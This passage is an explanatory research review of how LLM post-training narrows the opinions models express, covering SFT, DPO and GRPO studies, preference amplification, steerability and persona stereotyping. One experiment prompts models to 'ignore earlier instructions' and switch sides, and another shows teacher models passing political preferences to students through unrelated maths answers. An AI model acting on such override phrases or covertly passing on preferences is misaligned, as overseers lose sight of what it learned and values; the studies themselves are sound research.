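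Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and compared their method with DPO at various sampling temperatures, since raising the temperature is the usual way to get more variety. They measured variety across 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, and quality in three ways. Their method gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling in all nine combinations of measures, and a better one than DPO with more careful sampling methods in six of the nine.

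They also had the models write 32 answers to each statement in the Political Compass quiz, and used GPT-4o mini to rate how far each answer agreed with the statement. With α at twice λ, answers to the typical statement varied more than DPO's, and about as much as DPO's at a temperature of 1.4. The high-temperature answers often turned into fragments of code and other languages. GPT-4o mini rated one of these as strong agreement, so some of the measured spread was noise. The test measured only how widely the answers varied, not whether their shares matched those of the raters or any other population.

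Variety also made first attempts less accurate. On school-level maths problems of medium difficulty, DPO was right on 8.95 percent of first attempts, and the mildest version of the new method on 5.79 percent. But on the hardest problems, the new method was ahead after 128 attempts, at 58 percent against 49, because it tried more approaches. Slocum and colleagues found that performance was best with α somewhere between λ and 1, so the setting that reproduces the raters' split doesn't produce the best assistant.

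Xiao and colleagues propose preference-matching regularization, which aims to match raters' preferences exactly. By the solution above, if the objective is expected reward plus entropy with a weight of 1, and has no term for closeness to the starting model, the best policy gives each answer with probability proportional to e^r. Under Bradley-Terry these are the raters' own proportions, so a 60/40 split among raters yields a 60/40 split in answers. But without the closeness term, the starting model no longer pushes the policy towards fluent text. Because there are vastly more nonsensical strings than sensible replies, the entropy bonus favours nonsense unless the reward model scores all of it very low.

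Sinha and colleagues modify GRPO by dividing each answer's reward by that answer's share of its group. If six of eight attempts compare time to a river and two compare it to a thief, and each earns a reward of 1, the river attempts receive 1.33 each and the thief attempts receive 4 each. This cancels the advantage of being common, and in their analysis the model settles on answers in proportion to their rewards. On a small grid with four equally good destinations, ordinary GRPO ended up at one of them, while the modified version reached all four.

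None of these results concerns opinions, and the method would be awkward to apply to them. Bradley-Terry determines only the differences between scores, so a reward model that scores the diary answers 1.405 and 1 is equivalent to one that scores them 10.405 and 10. But choosing answers in proportion to reward gives answer A a probability of 58 percent in the first case and 51 percent in the second.

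All three methods derive the spread of answers from the raters or the reward. Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose it, in a method called stance-distribution matching. The developer sets a target share for each perspective, and training adds a second penalty, here with weight μ, for departing from the target. In the ideal solution, each perspective's share is proportional to

(its share under ordinary RLHF)^(λ/(λ + μ)) × (its target share)^(μ/(λ + μ))

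For the diary question with a 50/50 target and μ = 1, the correction gives answer A a share of 59.1 percent at λ = 0.1 and 59.9 percent at λ = 0.01. Ordinary RLHF gives it 98.3 percent and almost 100 percent at the same values. With the correction, the minority view's share does not fall to zero, however small λ becomes. Within each perspective, the ideal policy still prefers the better-rewarded answers in the same proportions as before, so the correction doesn't reward badly written minority answers.

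In practice, one language model decides which prompts involve the chosen dimension, and another rates each answer from 1 to 7. Training then matches the ratings pooled across all the relevant prompts, because estimating a separate distribution for every prompt would take too many samples. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural anyway, but a model could meet it by always telling parents that they may read a diary and never that they may search a phone. Its pooled answers would be balanced, yet everyone who asked about diaries would hear the same view.

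Two runs tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the first, the reward favoured competitive achievement, while the target covered attitudes to authority. The probability of achievement-oriented answers rose from 43 to 97 percent, and the KL divergence between the authority answers and their target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, with a reward for indulgence and a target for individualism, the divergence fell only from 1.12 to 0.67. Many of the individualism questions also involved indulgence, so the reward and the target conflicted. The same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, supplied the ratings for both training and evaluation, so any quirk in its judgments would have made the results look better than they were.

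Both targets also gave zero weight to a rating of 4, which the instructions define as balanced or neutral. In the individualism run, most of the improvement came from reducing such answers from 24 to 14 percent. A reply that set out both sides fairly would have counted against the model, so this version of the method rewards a varied set of one-sided answers.

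## Which training stages and which data cause the narrowing?

In the open models that researchers have followed through training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes most of the narrowing. The model learns the stances in the example answers along with the skills. Preference optimization narrows the model further if its training data contrasts different views, or if a lot of variety remains after SFT.

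### Fine-tuning data sets the stances

Bhatia and colleagues asked models their 550 questions at many points during training. They used four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3. They fine-tuned one copy of each on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and another on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers.

On immigration, the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points during training on WildChat, nearly all of it in the first 9 percent of training steps. During training on Alpaca, the same model's neutral share rose by 1 point and its supportive share by 15.

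The difference comes from the datasets. The researchers searched each one for examples similar to their test questions and sorted the answers by stance. About 72 percent of the WildChat answers were neutral, while 67 percent of the Alpaca answers were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so the stances are a side effect.

These two models narrowed differently. GPT-3.5 tended to refuse or stay neutral on such questions, so WildChat probably teaches a habit of not taking sides. Alpaca's answers were supportive across topics, which Bhatia and colleagues link to earlier findings that synthetic data is overly agreeable. A model that supports immigration and whatever else a question mentions may have learned to agree with people rather than to hold a political view.

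### How much each stage removes

Karouzos and colleagues directly measured the variety of answers from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They drew 16 answers to each prompt, converted them into embeddings, and averaged the distances between every pair. The prompts came from 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, maths and programming. One task used 500 prompts from PRISM, a collection of value-related prompts written by people in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues also took their questions from PRISM.

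The Allen Institute trained several versions of Olmo 3. The Think models, which reason at length before answering, learned in SFT from examples by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The Instruct models, which answer directly, learned from about as many examples but from more sources, including three generations of OpenAI's GPT models. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage. The PRISM columns are ratios of the distances that Karouzos and colleagues report.

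| After this stage | Think, all tasks | Instruct, all tasks | Think, PRISM | Instruct, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38% | 62% | 25% | 35% |
| DPO | 34% | 39% | 22% | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% | 22% | 22% |

On average, the Think line lost 62 percent of its variety at SFT and little afterwards. The Instruct line lost 38 percent at SFT and another 23 points at DPO.

The 38 percent is misleading on its own because the Instruct line's SFT started from the Think SFT model, which had already lost 62 percent, rather than from the base model. Training on broader data therefore restored some variety.

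Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's steep fall in variety on PRISM to its two teachers, whose answers couldn't represent enough perspectives. But the Instruct line, which had broader sources, ended at the same 22 percent. They conclude more cautiously overall that the data determines when and how sharply variety falls, but not how low it ends up. Even that is uncertain, because every Olmo 3 model that learned from the broad data had learned from the two teachers first.

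SFT still caused most of the narrowing on PRISM in both lines. About 97 percent of the Think line's total narrowing and about 84 percent of the Instruct line's were present after SFT.

Six other Olmo 3 models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO. They kept 93 percent of the base model's variety on average, and 90 to 98 percent on PRISM. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to narrow a model much, even without a KL penalty. But these models are far less capable, solving 50 to 61 percent of school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for the finished Think model.

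Reinforcement learning can narrow a model that has already been through the earlier training stages. On maths problems, it removed 37 percent of the base model's variety from the Instruct line, more than on any other task. On the same problems, the model trained on maths rewards directly from the base lost only about 10 percent.

On PRISM, the finished Think model's answers were more similar in content than the base model's but more varied in wording, with a measure of distinct word sequences rising from 0.24 to 0.74. A reader comparing two of the Think model's answers might not notice that they made the same points.

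### Fewer errors or fewer views?

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety both over all 16 answers and over only the correct ones, to separate the removal of wrong answers from real narrowing.

Suppose that a base model's answers to a programming problem are 0.30 apart on average, and that its correct answers are 0.20 apart. After post-training, the figures are 0.10 and 0.08. Total variety has fallen by 0.20, and variety among correct answers by 0.12. By this method, 60 percent of the loss is real narrowing, because the model now solves the problem in fewer ways, and the other 40 percent comes from removing errors. (The figures are invented.)

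The share of the loss due to narrowing among correct answers depended heavily on the task. It was less than 10 percent on the programming benchmark HumanEval, 57 to 64 percent on three sets of maths problems, and 83 percent on a test of following instructions.

The researchers could check answers in this way on only six of the 15 tasks, and PRISM isn't one of them. If real narrowing on PRISM fell within the range of those six, it would account for anywhere from under 8 to about 65 of the 78 points of lost variety.

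A weaker filter might help. A base model asked whether eating meat is wrong may reply with more questions or drift into a recipe. A judge could discard replies that don't address the question and keep the rest, whatever their position. Comparing the remaining answers before and after post-training would show how much of the lost variety was variety in views. The judge would still have to decide whether a rambling reply counts as an answer, but that is easier than deciding whether its position is right.

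### When preference optimization changes stances

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained their models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, with DPO and SimPO. SimPO resembles DPO but has no term to keep the model close to its starting point, and its training signal fades once the model favors the preferred answer by a set margin.

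They conclude that these methods changed the models' stances very little. Most of the preferred and rejected answers in the datasets take similar positions and differ in length, tone or style, so they contain little signal about values. Some of the shifts they describe as low are fairly large, though. On climate change, the supportive share rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, both more than the 15-point shift Alpaca caused on immigration.

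To find out whether the algorithms or the data limited the change, the researchers made their own preference data. They had a model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then marked the supportive answer as preferred throughout one version of the dataset and the opposing answer throughout the other.

When the data favoured support for immigration, DPO raised the small Llama model's share of supportive responses by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, but PPO didn't change it. When the data favoured opposition, which the model had rarely expressed after SFT, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition.

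Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to the KL penalty, and PPO shifted stances more when they weakened the penalty. They report the opposite for DPO, where a smaller penalty weight kept the model closer to its starting point. This contradicts DPO's ideal solution, in which a smaller weight raises the raters' odds to a higher power and so moves the model further. Real training stops before the optimum, so that solution may not predict well how DPO responds to its settings in a short run.

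These results also explain why studies seem to conflict on whether SFT or preference optimization matters more. Bhatia and colleagues measured average stances, while Karouzos and colleagues measured how similar the answers were to one another. A model might give four quite different neutral answers about immigration before DPO and four near-copies of one neutral answer afterwards, which would leave its stance distribution the same but remove most of the variety in its answers.

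The order of the stages matters too. By the time DPO began, the Think line had lost so much variety that little was left to remove. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the preferred and rejected answers were both close to what the model already said, which gave DPO a weak signal. The Instruct line had more variety left, and DPO removed much of it.

SFT therefore usually has the larger effect, because it comes first and its example answers express a stance whenever they touch a contested subject. Preference optimization can still have a large effect if the preferred and rejected answers consistently take different stances. For example, a developer who had raters choose between answers on abortion would have data much more like Bhatia and colleagues' artificial pairs than like UltraFeedback.

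### Training on an uneven mixture of opinions

None of this shows what a model does when its training data contains two opinions in known proportions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took OpinionQA questions on which the most common answers of two groups fall on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, more and less educated people, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They had a language model reword half the questions 25 times each and used only the rewordings for training.

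For each pair of groups, they made eleven versions of the training data. In the party data, the share of answers matching the Democratic majority went from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and the rest matched the Republican majority. They trained three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along five paths:

- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

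Every stage before the last used evenly mixed data, so most models had no strong preference when the last stage began.

The researchers then counted how often each model's answer matched one group's majority rather than the other's. If 70 percent of the training answers were Democratic and the model matched the Democrats' majority answer on 82 percent of questions, it had amplified the imbalance by 12 points.

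All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions the training data covered. The amplification averaged between 11 and 15 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and group pair, and 5.5 points in the other. These averages are over the five paths and the eight uneven mixtures, leaving out 0 and 100 percent. The highest possible average is 25 points, since a model can't agree with a group more than 100 percent of the time.

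Liu and colleagues found amplification both when they took the model's most probable option as its answer and when they used the full answer probabilities. The first method alone could have created the effect. Under it, a model that learned a 60/40 split perfectly, and gave the Democratic answer a 60 percent probability on every question, would seem to side with Democrats every time. The researchers warn that the ranking of the five paths may change when the full probabilities are used, so the ranking is less certain than the amplification.

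With the original scoring, the two paths that ended in GRPO amplified least. This is surprising, because GRPO had no KL penalty here and its reward favoured the majority's answer more often than the minority's. A model that maximized reward would always give the majority's answer. But GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all choose the same option. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that a later GRPO stage gets little signal, which would explain why the path with DPO and then GRPO amplified least of all.

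On the other half of the questions, which were not in the training data, answers still moved towards the majority in the data, though usually by less than the data's imbalance. So a model that learns Democratic answers to some questions also becomes more Democratic on others. This linked generalization is evidence against the idea that training attaches separate answers to separate questions.

The amplification was smaller when Liu and colleagues trained other versions of the models to write out reasons before answering. Those models' agreement with each group stayed close to that group's share of the data.

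Karouzos and colleagues found no similar benefit in Olmo 3, where the reasoning models ended up about as narrow as the others. They also made the Think models skip their reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section before the answer. They conclude that this restored no variety on any task, but in their own figures, the variety of the finished Think model's news summaries rose from 0.09 to 0.22, against 0.28 for the base model. The summaries were also much worse, so part of the added variety was probably error. On PRISM, variety rose only from 0.091 to 0.102.

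The two studies are compatible because Liu and colleagues measure whether a model reproduces a known mixture of opinions, while Karouzos and colleagues measure how similar its answers are. With reasoning, a model might express opinions in roughly the same proportions as its training data and still write the same few paragraphs each time.

### Can fine-tuned answers be too varied?

If SFT teaches a model to reproduce its examples, it should also be able to teach variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tests this by measuring the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, which is the sum of the squares of each answer's share. Dividing the model's chance by the human population's gives a ratio that is above 1 if the model's answers are less varied than people's, and below 1 if they are more varied.

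In the invented country from the divorce example, which splits 50/30/20, two randomly chosen people give the same answer with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Two answers from the post-trained model, which splits 95/3/2, match with probability 0.90, a ratio of 2.4 to the country's figure. The base model splits 40/35/25, which gives a probability of 0.345 and a ratio of 0.91, so its answers are slightly more varied than the country's.

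Training on a limited sample can make a model's answers too uniform or too varied. If people split 60/40, their match rate is 0.52. Two training runs on different samples of their answers might produce models that split 70/30 and 50/50. The average split is still 60/40, but the match rates are 0.58 and 0.50, which average 0.54, so random differences between runs make models look too uniform on average. If every run instead underrated the popular answer and produced a 50/50 model, the match rate would be 0.50, which is too low. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between people's match rate and the model's is at most the square root of the KL divergence between their answers. A model that learns people's answers closely enough must therefore also be about as varied as they are.

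One study fine-tuned four small, already post-trained models on individual answers to three large opinion surveys, with a demographic group named in each prompt. Beforehand, three of the models were too uniform, with typical ratios from 1.6 to 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, every model's typical ratio was within 10 percent of 1 on every survey.

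Small amounts of data could make things worse. The model that started near 1 rose to 2.2 on one of the surveys before recovering.

None of the models started out clearly too varied on the surveys, but two did on programming problems. Their programs were as little as 0.74 times as similar to one another as accepted human solutions were, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved this ratio closer to 1. In another experiment, small models that learned an artificial language from scratch were also too varied when they had seen very little of it.

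This suggests that the examples cause the narrowing in SFT. If they come from thousands of people who disagree, a model can learn to give their different answers in the same proportions. The millions of examples for Olmo 3's Think line came mostly from two models, so SFT should produce a model about as uniform as those two.

A match rate measures only how spread out the answers are. A model that splits 20/50/30 on divorce would have a ratio of exactly 1 against a country that splits 50/30/20, even though its most common answer is different. The prompts also named the group to answer for, so these results don't show that a model would give varied answers when no group is named.

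Liu and colleagues' results are harder to fit with this account, since SFT alone also amplified imbalances in their models. Part of the reason may be that their datasets were small. They had 1,300 to 2,500 examples, fewer than Skobelev and colleagues' models needed to become well calibrated, and came from 100 questions or fewer. Training three times on 25 rewordings of one question, as Liu and colleagues did, could make a model overconfident about that question. However, adding general training data to dilute the opinions didn't remove the amplification.

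### What further training can undo

Liu and colleagues tested whether a learned preference can be reversed. They first trained eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B to hold party preferences ranging from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then trained each copy further on every mixture of opinions.

A second round of SFT on data with 40 to 60 percent Democratic answers made each model side with the two parties about equally, whatever its initial preference. DPO on evenly mixed data changed the models' preferences only slightly, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. Some models whose training included GRPO couldn't reach balance with any mixture. SFT is therefore the most predictable way to correct a preference, but it also amplified imbalances more than most of the other methods.

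The earlier preference could still leave a trace after a later stage reversed it. Liu and colleagues further fine-tuned fully trained models on answers from the opposite party. For models with three training stages, the table shows how many of the answers that had matched the model's own party switched to the other party's.

| Preference after the last stage | Same preference after the first stage | No clear preference after the first stage | Opposite preference after the first stage |
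|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 28% | 41% | 83% |
| Republican | 25% | 44% | 62% |

Models that had once held the opposite view shifted to it much more readily than models that had always held their current view. The differences were smaller in models with two training stages, at 26, 29 and 37 percent for Democratic models and 20, 36 and 35 percent for Republican ones.

This resembles what the reversal test looks for, since training seems to have hidden the earlier preference without erasing it. But the researchers counted a model as Democratic if it sided with Democrats more than 60 percent of the time. Those that had switched sides may have ended with weaker preferences, which would be easier to change. The extra training also taught the opposing answers directly, while the strongest version of the test would use unrelated text. And the preference that returned came from SFT, not from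 the base model.

When the researchers told the models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the opposing party's answer, models with no clear preference after the first stage usually switched more often than models that had started with one. Among models that were Democratic after the second stage, those that had started neutral switched on 39 percent of questions, those that had started Democratic on 14 percent, and those that had started Republican on 2 percent. A model can therefore resist a prompt to change its view and still be easy to retrain.

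### How preferences pass from one model to another

Since language models now write many of the example answers for SFT, a preference in one model can spread to other models. Liu and colleagues tested whether this happens even when the examples contain no opinions. For each pair of groups, they chose Llama 3.1 8B models with opposite preferences as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three benchmarks on common sense, academic knowledge and school maths. The researchers then trained smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on those answers and gave them the opinion questions.

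The smaller models took on their teachers' preferences. For example, models with a Democratic-leaning teacher sided with Democrats more than models with a Republican-leaning one did. This pattern held in every breakdown of the results, whether by benchmark, group pair, smaller model or the teacher's training path. The effect also extended to questions that the teachers' opinion training hadn't covered. It was largest for teachers trained with SFT and then GRPO, and smallest for those trained with SFT and then DPO.

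Filtering political questions out of a training set may not stop a model from inheriting political preferences, because a teacher model can pass them on in its answers to maths problems. Using several teachers may not add much variety if they learned from similar sources. Karouzos and colleagues describe the two teachers behind Olmo 3's Think line as coming from related training lineages, and recommend using several models with more varied training.

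## Can a post-trained model still express the views it no longer gives by default?

A post-trained model can usually still express views it no longer gives by default, but less reliably than its base model, and its success depends heavily on the prompt. In one controlled experiment, one-sided training left a model almost unable to pick the opposing answer when told to, but it could still argue for that answer in its own words. Released assistants describe the range of people's opinions well. They are worse at answering as a particular person would, and they often produce stereotypes when speaking for a social group.

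### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a disagreement and then asked for the other side. They used the same questions as in their RLHF experiments, which are two-choice everyday decisions from the CDEval benchmark and cover six cultural dimensions. One question is whether to fix a trip's itinerary in advance or leave it open, which separates people who want predictability from people comfortable with uncertainty. The other five dimensions concern authority, loyalty to the group, competitive achievement, planning for the future and enjoyment of life.

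The researchers made twelve copies of each of three models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini) and used SFT to train each copy towards one end of one dimension. They left every question about work and family, and a third of the other questions, out of training to test the copies on new topics as well as new questions.

They measured default behaviour by asking each question without naming a perspective. To test steering, they described one end of the dimension as a principle and told the model to follow it "even when it conflicts with what you would otherwise prefer, believe, or recommend". To test recognition, they described the principle and asked which of the two answers fitted it better. A question counted as steerable, or as recognized, only if the model chose correctly for both ends. They also averaged results over both orders of the options, so a preference for the letter A couldn't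 decide the outcome.

The table shows Llama 3.1's results on questions it hadn't seen. The last column shows results after a second round of training, on recognition questions only. In the free-text rows, the model answered in a few sentences, and another model rated the answer's position on the seven-point scale used earlier. A 4 is balanced, and a 7 is fully on the trained side for default answers or fully on the requested side for steered answers.

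| Measure | Starting model | After one-sided SFT | After recognition tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default choice is on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes the answer for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text: default position | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text: position when told which side to take | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

(The starting defaults of 50 percent and 4.00 follow from averaging over copies trained in opposite directions.)

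The default shifted quickly, and steerability fell with it to 27 percent after 48 of roughly 1,400 training updates. The final figures were almost identical for work and family questions, so the copies had learned to favour one side of a value, not just answers about travel or school.

The free-text ratings fell much less. When the researchers told the copies to argue against their training, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, still on the requested side of the scale. Yet the same copies almost never chose the requested option from a pair. The fall to 0.9 percent therefore overstates how much of the opposing outlook they had lost, though the free-text decline is also real.

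A model can also acquire a one-sided default with very little loss of steerability. In the DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini, the default became one-sided at every penalty weight, but steerability and recognition both stayed above 80 percent with the strongest penalty (λ = 2). With the weakest (λ = 0.05), both fell below 25 percent. Developers could apparently give a model a firm default and still keep the alternatives available, at least on questions like these.

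One view displacing another doesn't fully explain the RLHF results. In free text, steerability fell furthest at λ = 0.1, to 4.31, although the default there hadn't moved towards the rewarded side. At λ = 0.001, where the default moved most, steerability ended at 5.38. The λ = 0.1 models put only 13 percent of their probability on the two answer letters, and about three in ten of their free answers were malformed, so some of the lost steerability probably came from general damage to the models' ability to answer.

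### Can't or won't?

Dierking and colleagues call it a "can't" failure when a model doesn't recognize the requested view, and a "won't" failure when it recognizes the view but doesn't give it. If post-training gives a model one firm ethic, we should expect "won't" failures.

The trained Llama copies mostly showed the first kind. Going by their final figures, they failed both tests on at least 88 percent of questions and recognized the right answer but didn't give it on 10 or 11 percent.

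"Can't" may not describe these failures well. Passing the recognition test on a question requires a different answer for each end, so a copy that always picks the trained answer will fail every question. When steering failed, the copies did choose the trained answer whichever side the prompt requested. This habit could hide an understanding of the other side, and the free-text results suggest that it did.

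The starting model also followed instructions on 88 percent of questions but passed the recognition test on 76 percent. So on at least 12 percent of questions, it gave the requested answer without passing the test that is supposed to measure whether it knows which answer that is.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Pew survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposite majority views. Before training, Llama recognized both groups' answers on 13 percent of the political questions and could be steered to give both on 46 percent. One-sided training raised recognition to 33 percent but lowered steerability to 31 percent. On party politics, recognizing a group's answer and being able to give it are therefore less closely linked than the main experiment suggests.

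### Bringing the other side back

Recognition tuning is an attempt to restore the missing views without changing the default. Dierking and colleagues trained the one-sided Llama copies to pick the answer that matched a stated principle, for both ends of each dimension. They never told a model to adopt a principle during this training, but steerability still rose from near zero to over 90 percent after a small number of updates. The default stayed on the side it was originally trained on for 90 percent of questions.

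Results varied among the twelve copies. Steerability recovered to at least 77 percent in all of them, but the default fell to 35 percent in one copy trained to favour short-term over long-term commitments. Another copy wrote valid free answers only 21 percent of the time after tuning.

This quick return doesn't settle the reversal test, because the experiment has no comparison with a model that never had the outlook. The recognition prompts also closely resemble the steering prompts, and the researchers accept that practice on one may have carried over to the other. The Pew results make this more likely. After tuning, steerability was 66 percent on political questions and 78 percent on religious ones, compared with 46 and 42 percent before any one-sided training. If tuning had only restored an ability the models already had, steerability shouldn't have ended up so far above its original level.

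The one-sided training also differed greatly from normal practice. Each copy learned from a couple of hundred questions that all favoured the same view, while a released assistant learns from a very wide mix of tasks, many of which require it to follow instructions about tone or role. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and say they didn't intend the setup to represent deployed models. GPT-4 wrote the CDEval questions, which include topics such as itineraries that few people would consider moral issues. The experiment is good evidence that training towards one view can weaken access to another, but it can't show how much this has happened in a given chatbot.

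### Answering as one particular person

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that require a model to use new information in the prompt to override its prior expectations, which the paper calls in-context steerability. In one kind of task, the prompt contains several of a person's survey answers, and the model has to predict the next one.

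Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot answers a person prefers, which is close to what post-training teaches. Each tuned model used whichever of three prompt formats suited it best, so an unfamiliar format doesn't explain the lower accuracy. On ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, with examples supplied in the same way, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2.

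The losses often look more like overconfidence than ignorance. The table gives results for individual World Values Survey respondents. "Loss" is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Loss, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% → 40.4% | 1.50 → 4.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 1.74 → 4.35 |
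| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% → 39.4% | 1.57 → 1.76 |

The tuned models guessed the person's answer nearly as often as the base models did. But when Gemma guessed wrongly, it had given the right answer almost no probability. A loss of 1.50 corresponds to always giving the true answer a probability of 22 percent, and a loss of 4.10 to always giving it less than 2 percent. On this task at least, the tuned models still picked up much of a person's outlook from a few answers, but their probabilities mostly no longer reflected how likely they were to be wrong.

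The paper's method, Spectrum Tuning, is a form of SFT that tries to prevent this. Each training text describes a source, such as a survey respondent or a random process, and then lists many of its outputs in random order. The model is trained to predict only the outputs. To predict the first one well, it has to spread its probability over the source's plausible outputs, and to predict later ones well, it has to update on those it has already seen. After training on about 39,000 such texts, models usually matched or beat their base versions on tasks from new datasets. On GlobalOpinionQA, for example, Gemma's divergence from the survey answers was 0.094 for the base model, 0.270 after instruction tuning and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning.

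Sorensen and colleagues normally start from the base model, but in a side experiment they also tried starting from the instruction-tuned one. Averaged over models and datasets, the divergence from human and other target distributions after training was 0.069 from either starting point, although the instruction-tuned models had begun at 0.228. So a modest amount of training brought the assistants to almost the same divergence as models that had never been assistants. This is better evidence on reversal than recognition tuning, because it includes the base model for comparison and tests on unrelated datasets. It still isn't a pure test of what survived post-training, since the new training directly taught the models to match varied opinions, much as the second round of SFT in the party-preference experiments taught opposing answers.

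### Knowing the spread of opinion

A model may have accurate information about how opinions vary and still be unable to express those opinions in the right proportions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time, one answer per call. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to write out the distribution instead, it gave 70 and 30.

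Describing a distribution that is already in the prompt is little more than copying, so the test on public opinion is more informative. In that test, GPT-4o answered 100 questions from OpinionQA as 100 simulated Americans, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey results, meaning that 46 percent of the answers would have to change to match. GPT-4o then estimated directly how the public had answered, once per question and with no personas, and the distance fell to 0.22.

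Repeated calls showed why the simulated public was so far off. For 57 percent of combinations of persona and question, the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls. A real person would also mostly give the same answer each time, but a persona made of six demographic facts describes many people who disagree with one another.

This failure has little to do with values. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78 percent of calls, and when it was told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in about half. Jang and colleagues found that tuned models in all three families tested were worse than their base versions at giving answers in requested proportions. In the OLMo 2 models, the error grew at every stage of post-training. If a persona always gives the same opinion, the cause may therefore be a general loss of randomness rather than a change in outlook.

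*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a prompting method that uses the same difference between describing and sampling. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers at once, each with a probability. Instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user asks for five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. The paper reports that this made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, and recovered about two-thirds of a base model's diversity.

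Zhang and colleagues trace the original loss to typicality bias, a tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. In their model, a rater's reward for an answer is its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Maximizing this reward with a KL penalty of weight λ raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/λ. With invented values of 0.5 for α and 0.1 for λ, the power is 6, and two equally good answers that the base model gives 60 and 40 percent of the time end up at 92 and 8. As evidence, they use 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, in which raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The more probable answers may also have been clearer, which correctness ratings wouldn't capture.

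In verbalized sampling, asking for probabilities may help less than asking for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers without probabilities, and sometimes worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the answers within 100 attempts when asked for all of them, and 87 percent when also asked for probabilities in the same prompt.

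Most of the tasks in this work involve creative writing or lists of facts, but Jang and colleagues tried verbalized sampling on their survey questions. It performed no differently from asking the model to estimate the public's answers. A model asked for five views on whether nurses may strike, with probabilities, gives something like a poll report. This is useful for learning what people think, but a model with one firm view of its own could write the same report.

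*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) also recovers variety, by restoring the earlier weights in a chosen block of a post-trained model's layers. This made answers more varied in three model families, including when the prompts used verbalized sampling. Restoring the same number of layers at the start or end of the network worked less well, which helps to locate the narrowing. The result is poor evidence that the assistant had kept its other outlooks, because restoring old weights would bring back even outlooks that training had erased.

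### When a group's view comes out as a stereotype

The simplest way to ask a model for another view is to name the kind of person who holds it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares the answers four models, including GPT-4, gave to such prompts with answers from 3,200 people. For each of 16 identities, the researchers collected answers from members of the group and from outsiders imitating a member, then measured which set the models' answers resembled more.

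When asked what it is like to have a given identity, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The results for political opinions were similar for the last two groups but not for White people. Asked for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, GPT-4 wrote that "My perspectives are rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me", whereas most blind people would presumably talk about border policy.

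Wang and colleagues' explanation is that people seldom state their race or disability when they write about other things, so a phrase such as "a blind person" appears largely in writing about blind people, much of it by others. A base model may have learned a great deal from blind authors whose text never identified them as blind. In that case, prompting the model with the label elicits the wrong part of what it learned. The researchers found some support for this when they replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. The change often, though not always, brought the answers closer to those of group members.

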